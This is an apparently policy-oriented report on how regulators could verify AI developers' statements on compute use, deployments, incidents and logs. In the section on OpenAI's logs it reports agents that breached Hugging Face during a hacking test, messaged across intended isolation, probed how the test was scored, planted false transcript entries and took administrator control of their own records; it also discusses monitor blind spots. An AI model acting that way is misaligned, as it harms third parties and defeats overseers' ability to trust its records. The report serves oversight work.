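A firm could also forge its checkpoints, for example by joining parts of two different runs and presenting them as one. Only the interval at the join would be false, so a random sample would probably miss it. Baker and colleagues suggest testing every interval for sudden jumps in the parameters, which takes little compute. A firm could also write "training" code that doesn't use the data and instead copies in parameters prepared earlier. To make forgery harder, the examiner could require random starting parameters and a random order for the data, and check whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it most recently trained on.

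Baker and colleagues say that experiments published by Choi and others in 2023 give these defences some support, but that the tests were limited. The random-order rule also doesn't suit reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own training data as it trains. Re-running is therefore a promising check on ordinary training, but nobody has shown that it works against a large developer trying to deceive the examiner.

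### Recording network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a device that would record evidence of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. For each piece of data, the device would calculate a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. The regulator would receive only the hashes, and the firm would keep the data.

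If an examiner later asked for the data behind a particular hash, the firm would have to produce the exact original, because any other data would give a different hash. So the firm couldn't make up new traffic data after learning which records the examiner wanted. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random requests would give a 96 per cent chance of finding misreporting that affected 0.1 per cent of the records.

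The device has been specified in detail but not built. A demonstration version is expected to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device should make it hard for a firm to send the results of secret training out over the network without leaving evidence, though it would not directly prevent the training. Someone could still carry the results out on a drive, so the site would need guards or cameras. How to repeat the computation behind the recorded traffic also remains unresolved.

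Baker and colleagues also consider recording the traffic between chips, which would reveal more about the work itself. Connections between individual chips are proprietary and hard to tap. Recording all the traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive at each recording point every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the device would have to keep only a random sample or analyse the data immediately. No one yet knows how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only its declared work.

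### Counting inside the chip

The most direct check would be a trustworthy meter in each accelerator. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has counters for FLOP and memory traffic, which a cooperative firm could use to measure utilisation for its statement. But the counters are meant for finding faults, and a dishonest operator could access them through the chip's built-in software.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. The monitoring processors could jointly confirm that a firm had trained a model with fewer than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved technical problems. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to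 develop secure meters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

### Costs and trade secrets

For the invented firm, keeping the records would cost little compared with training the model. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, the large run cost about $138 million, so repeating 1 per cent of it would cost about $1.4 million. If each checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter, including the working values needed to resume training, 1,000 checkpoints take up about 7,700 terabytes. The drives to store them would cost about $350,000 at the 2024 price Baker and colleagues use, before backups and replacements.

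The regulator's costs may be harder to meet. It needs staff who understand the job logs, and it has to maintain computers that can repeat the work. Avellar and Grunewald already consider BIS short of money and modern technology. Comparing invoices, logs and bills needs much less expertise, so an examiner could do that for every large firm and repeat training only when a run is close to a threshold or the logs are inconsistent. Better access can also replace some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections can often substitute for devices that don't exist yet.

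The records differ widely in how much a competitor could learn from them.

| Record | What a competitor could learn | How to limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly totals | The size and timing of the next model | Keep the statement confidential |
| Job logs | Research priorities and failed experiments | Read them at the firm |
| Detailed power readings | When training starts and stops | Analyse them on site and send out only alarms |
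| Checkpoints and training code | The model itself and how the firm made it | Repeat the work in a facility that both sides guard |

In the shared facility that Baker and colleagues describe, the regulator would supply and protect the computers, and the firm would control what left the building. An examiner might leave with only a pass-or-fail result. Scher and Thiergart say it would be hard to build computing infrastructure that rival countries would both trust. A domestic regulator has an easier task because it doesn't need a rival country's trust.

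An examiner who takes no copy of the checkpoints, like an IAEA inspector who leaves a sensitive plant design on site, may struggle to prove later that the firm changed them. To address this, the firm could use ordinary software to hash its checkpoints and job logs, and send the hashes to the regulator with each quarterly statement. The hashes would reveal almost nothing about the model, but if the firm rewrote a log two years later, the log would no longer match the hash the regulator held.

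## How reports on AI deployments could be checked

A statement of compute use would show how many hours a firm spent on inference, but not what its models did in that time. The firm could have spent those hours answering customers' questions or running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) inside its own network. California's quarterly summaries cover the risks of internal use, but they report a firm's conclusions, which are harder for an examiner to test than counts. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes a federal bill with a similar design, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. Developers would send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of their risk assessments and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

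### What a deployment summary could count

| Line | What the firm would count | Records behind it | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in use | Every version that ran, released or not | Server logs, list of model versions | Customers' contracts, staff accounts |
| Volume | Requests, split between customers and the firm itself | Usage records | Bills, the firm's declared inference hours |
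| Internal agents | Average and highest number running, and the systems they could reach | Agent logs, lists of permissions | Computing hours set aside for internal work |
| Safeguards switched off | Each occasion, its length and who approved it | Change histories of the software settings | Requests in the usage records that the safeguard should have blocked |
| Incidents | Cases at each level of severity | Monitoring alerts, investigation files | Reports from victims, users and employees |

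Customer volume is the easiest line to check, because customers have their own copies of the bills. Nobody bills a firm for running its own agents, so an examiner checking the line for internal use has to rely mostly on the firm's logs. The summary would leave out the use of models that people download and run on their own computers, since the developer has no record of it.

The line on safeguards would have been informative in July 2026. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that block hacking requests on one model while it tested the model's hacking skills, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. There can be good reasons to turn a filter off for a test, but the number of occasions alone would be a poor measure of the risk. An engineer's ten-minute trial and a week-long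 test with thousands of agents would each count as one occasion, so the line should also give the number of agents involved.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies and third parties also track incidents in which an AI system subverts human control. The number recorded depends heavily on what the firm treats as an incident.

### How a low incident total can mislead

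Figures Anthropic has published about its own agents show how much the definition matters. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A live monitor checked the agents' actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviewed transcripts (records of what an agent did) afterwards. It flagged about 100,000 a week for more automated review and passed about 50 a week to people.

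Anthropic doesn't call any of these incidents, and many were probably harmless. But a firm with the same records could choose among very different totals for August:

| What the firm counts as an incident | Total for August |
|---|---|
| A transcript that the second system flagged | About 440,000 |
| A decision that the live monitor blocked | More than 21,000 |
| A case that the second system passed to a person | About 220 |

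A firm could truthfully report either 220 or 440,000. The lowest figure may also depend on how many cases staff have time to read. If a firm forwards the worst 50 cases every week, its total will be the same whether there were 60 serious cases that week or 600.

Weak detection has a similar effect. Suppose two firms each had 300 serious cases in the month. A firm whose monitors caught 90 per cent of them would report 270, while one whose monitors caught 10 per cent would report 30 and look nine times safer. A summary should therefore state the definition and estimate how many cases the monitors miss.

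An examiner could estimate how many serious cases the monitors missed by reading transcripts they did not flag, but a random sample would leave a lot of room for error. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. An examiner who read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and found no serious cases could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained one. Nearly 50,000 of 50 million transcripts could still contain a serious case.

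It would be more efficient for the examiner to have test agents attempt 200 forbidden actions and count how many the monitors caught. This would measure detection only for the kinds of misbehaviour the examiner had thought of.

He could also compare the published totals with each other. At 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, a billion decisions a month is only two to five decisions per transcript. That seems low for agents that do long tasks, so the two figures may cover different groups of agents.

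### An index that the company's own model rated

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, also includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, with no human involved. At level 4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

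Anthropic produced the index by having its own models rate internal messages and documents. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company thinks other labs could produce the same index, with third parties validating it.

A third party with access to the records could first check which tasks went into the index and whether a five-minute fix counted as much as a month-long experiment. Work that left no message or document may be missing. Human raters could then score a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's ratings. With 400 tasks, they could estimate to within about four percentage points the share that Claude led, although raters may also disagree about what "most of a task" means. For tasks at level 4, the agent logs and the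 history of changes to the code should show that Claude did most of the work.

The rating model cannot have been mistaking a tenth of human-led tasks for Claude's all along, because the February figure would then have been about 10 per cent or more. But the error could have grown since then, for example if staff now mention Claude more often when they describe their own work.

A report's results can depend on who chooses the sample. In an earlier Anthropic study, its models beat a researcher's choice of next step 64 per cent of the time, but Tom's Hardware notes that the company picked the 129 cases because the human's choice left room for improvement. Surveying employees instead has problems too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines one of Anthropic's risk reports, cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

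METR has since had much more access to Anthropic's data. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews to conclude that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding makes a large role for Claude more plausible, but it doesn't confirm the 26 per cent figure, because the speed of progress doesn't measure the share of work that Claude leads.

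### What reviewers learned from OpenAI's logs

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If OpenAI had compiled an incident total on 17 July, it could have left the attack out in good faith.

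OpenAI then invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour.

| | What the reviewers had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six days at OpenAI over three visits; interviews with nine researchers | Direct access to OpenAI's systems; the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning; more than 70,000 messages and files | A small share of the agents' activity and messages |
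| Scope | Seven agreed questions about 26 June to 13 July | Earlier incidents, later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of its safeguards and planned fixes |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms, and to say if important material was missing | The right to publish other non-public information without OpenAI's consent |

They learned a great deal that no total could have shown. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents identified the attack as outside their task, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

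METR also tested whether it had the full record. OpenAI first gave it about 285 transcripts, which staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the reviewers pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. The reviewers then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This check reconciled one set of logs with another, and it worked even though OpenAI held both.

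The agents had put false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. As far as the reviewers could tell, these were all small and obvious tests, but more skilful changes might have escaped notice. OpenAI says its agents had administrator control of the system holding the messages by 19 July, a day before it made the copy that the reviewers used. Retention rules usually assume that the firm is the one with a reason to alter its records, but logs of AI agents also have to be kept where the agents can't change them.

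The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the reviewers had to reconstruct those times and check their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. A broker-dealer's audit trail would have to include the time of every change.

The reviewers could not read everything, so they gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. One copy missed a large amount of data, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A more complete investigation would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training. The Decoder reports that METR accepts this could take weeks or months.

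### The EU's duty to keep logs

The OpenAI logs were less than a month old when the reviewers arrived, but an examiner who comes a year later needs a law that makes firms keep their logs. The EU's AI Act will require this for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people for credit. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act doesn't list the required entries for most systems. For those that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

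Article 19 requires the provider (usually the system's developer) to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep only the logs it controls. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Officials can obtain a provider's logs with a reasoned request.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

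Suppose an employer's system rejects an applicant on 10 January 2028. The employer may be able to delete the log after 10 July. If the applicant learns in September that the system rejected most applicants of her age, the record of her case may be gone. The technical documentation must be kept for ten years, but it describes how the system works in general. The Act also doesn't require the employer to send regular summaries of how many people the system rejected, so an official might have no reason to ask for the logs before they are deleted.

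### When keeping logs conflicts with privacy

Longer retention would help the applicant but expose more of what people tell an AI system in private. This conflict arose in a copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The dispute was over civil discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. OpenAI had to keep the records because of the lawsuit, and no regulator was examining them.

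The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep the output it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts ruled out storage. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved.

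The two sides also argued about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million without identifying details. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and provide only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, saying that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample was irrelevant. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The other conversations were relevant too, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. Wang considered the privacy protections adequate because OpenAI would remove identifying details, a court order limited who could see the sample, and the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held.

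A regulator would face the same choice. An examiner who receives only the conversations that match a search can count them, but can't work out how common the problem is without the others. Removing names doesn't make every conversation anonymous, because the remaining details can identify someone, as a colleague could recognise the injured warehouse worker.

The conflict is much weaker for a firm's internal agents, whose logs mostly concern code and experiments. A law could require firms to keep those logs for five years and ordinary users' chats for a much shorter time.

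### Full logs, samples or summaries

| Form of access | What an examiner could learn | What he could miss | Risk to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs | What happened in a particular case, and often why | Events that nobody logged, or that he has no time to read | High |
| Random sample | How common a behaviour is | Rare events | Lower, but identifying details may remain |
| Privacy-preserving summary | Broad patterns of use | Rare events, and mistakes by whoever made the summary | Lowest |

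The ChatGPT sample was very large, but it could still miss something rare. If one conversation in 100,000 involved help with a certain crime, the sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples. If only one in 10 million did, the sample would contain two on average, and there would be about a 14 per cent chance that it contained none.

Anthropic (2026) uses the third form in its Economic Index, which reports what people do with Claude without publishing their conversations. In the method Anthropic has described for this kind of analysis, a model writes a short description of each conversation, omitting private details, software groups similar descriptions, and the smallest groups are left out. Leaving out the smallest groups protects people with unusual conversations, but it could also remove the few conversations in which someone was trying to make a weapon. An outsider can't check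 the groups without seeing at least some of the conversations.

A regulator could combine the three by receiving summaries regularly, examining a random sample to test them, and reading full logs only for a suspected incident. All of this depends on the firm recording its activity honestly. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But he concludes that they are this ready only if the company running the model cooperates.

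### Public totals that outsiders can compare with data

The EU's Digital Services Act already combines public summaries with access to data. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish transparency reports twice a year, with information such as what content they removed and the error rates of their automated tools. They must also send the European Commission a statement of reasons for each removal or restriction, which goes into a public database. The researchers Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million of these statements with eight platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X (formerly Twitter).

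The Act also requires these platforms to assess their risks to society each year and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. The Commission can ask for the documents and for any data it needs to monitor compliance. Independent auditors check each platform once a year, but the platform hires and pays them, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to apply for data that platforms don't publish, to study risks such as harm to children. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

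Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data and for violations involving its blue checkmarks and advertisement database. In October 2025, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made it too hard for researchers to get public data. A similar right of access to AI logs could be useful, but a developer might dispute it for years, while logs kept for six months would be deleted.

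### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who already work at a company would not have to wait for such a dispute to end. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as its index. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also thought AI labs should rely on independent evaluators.

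This could remove several of the limits on METR's work at OpenAI. An evaluator who was there in early July could have looked at the logs before anyone decided which dates were in scope and before the agents could alter more of them. The evaluator could also have asked why staff had switched off a safeguard.

Access doesn't make an evaluator independent, though. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. But it acknowledged that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions. An unpaid evaluator may worry about losing access, much as the auditors in Gujarat worried about losing a client's fees.

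The company's control over publication can also prevent everyone else from checking the evaluator's work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a much weaker one against giving an unredacted copy to a regulator that must keep it confidential.

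The pledges would be more useful if a regulator chose the evaluators and received their reports directly, as bank supervisors do with the examiners they permanently assign to America's largest banks. As long as the pledges are voluntary, a company that dislikes its evaluators' findings can end the arrangement. The evaluators' departure would be a warning, though, if they were free to announce it.
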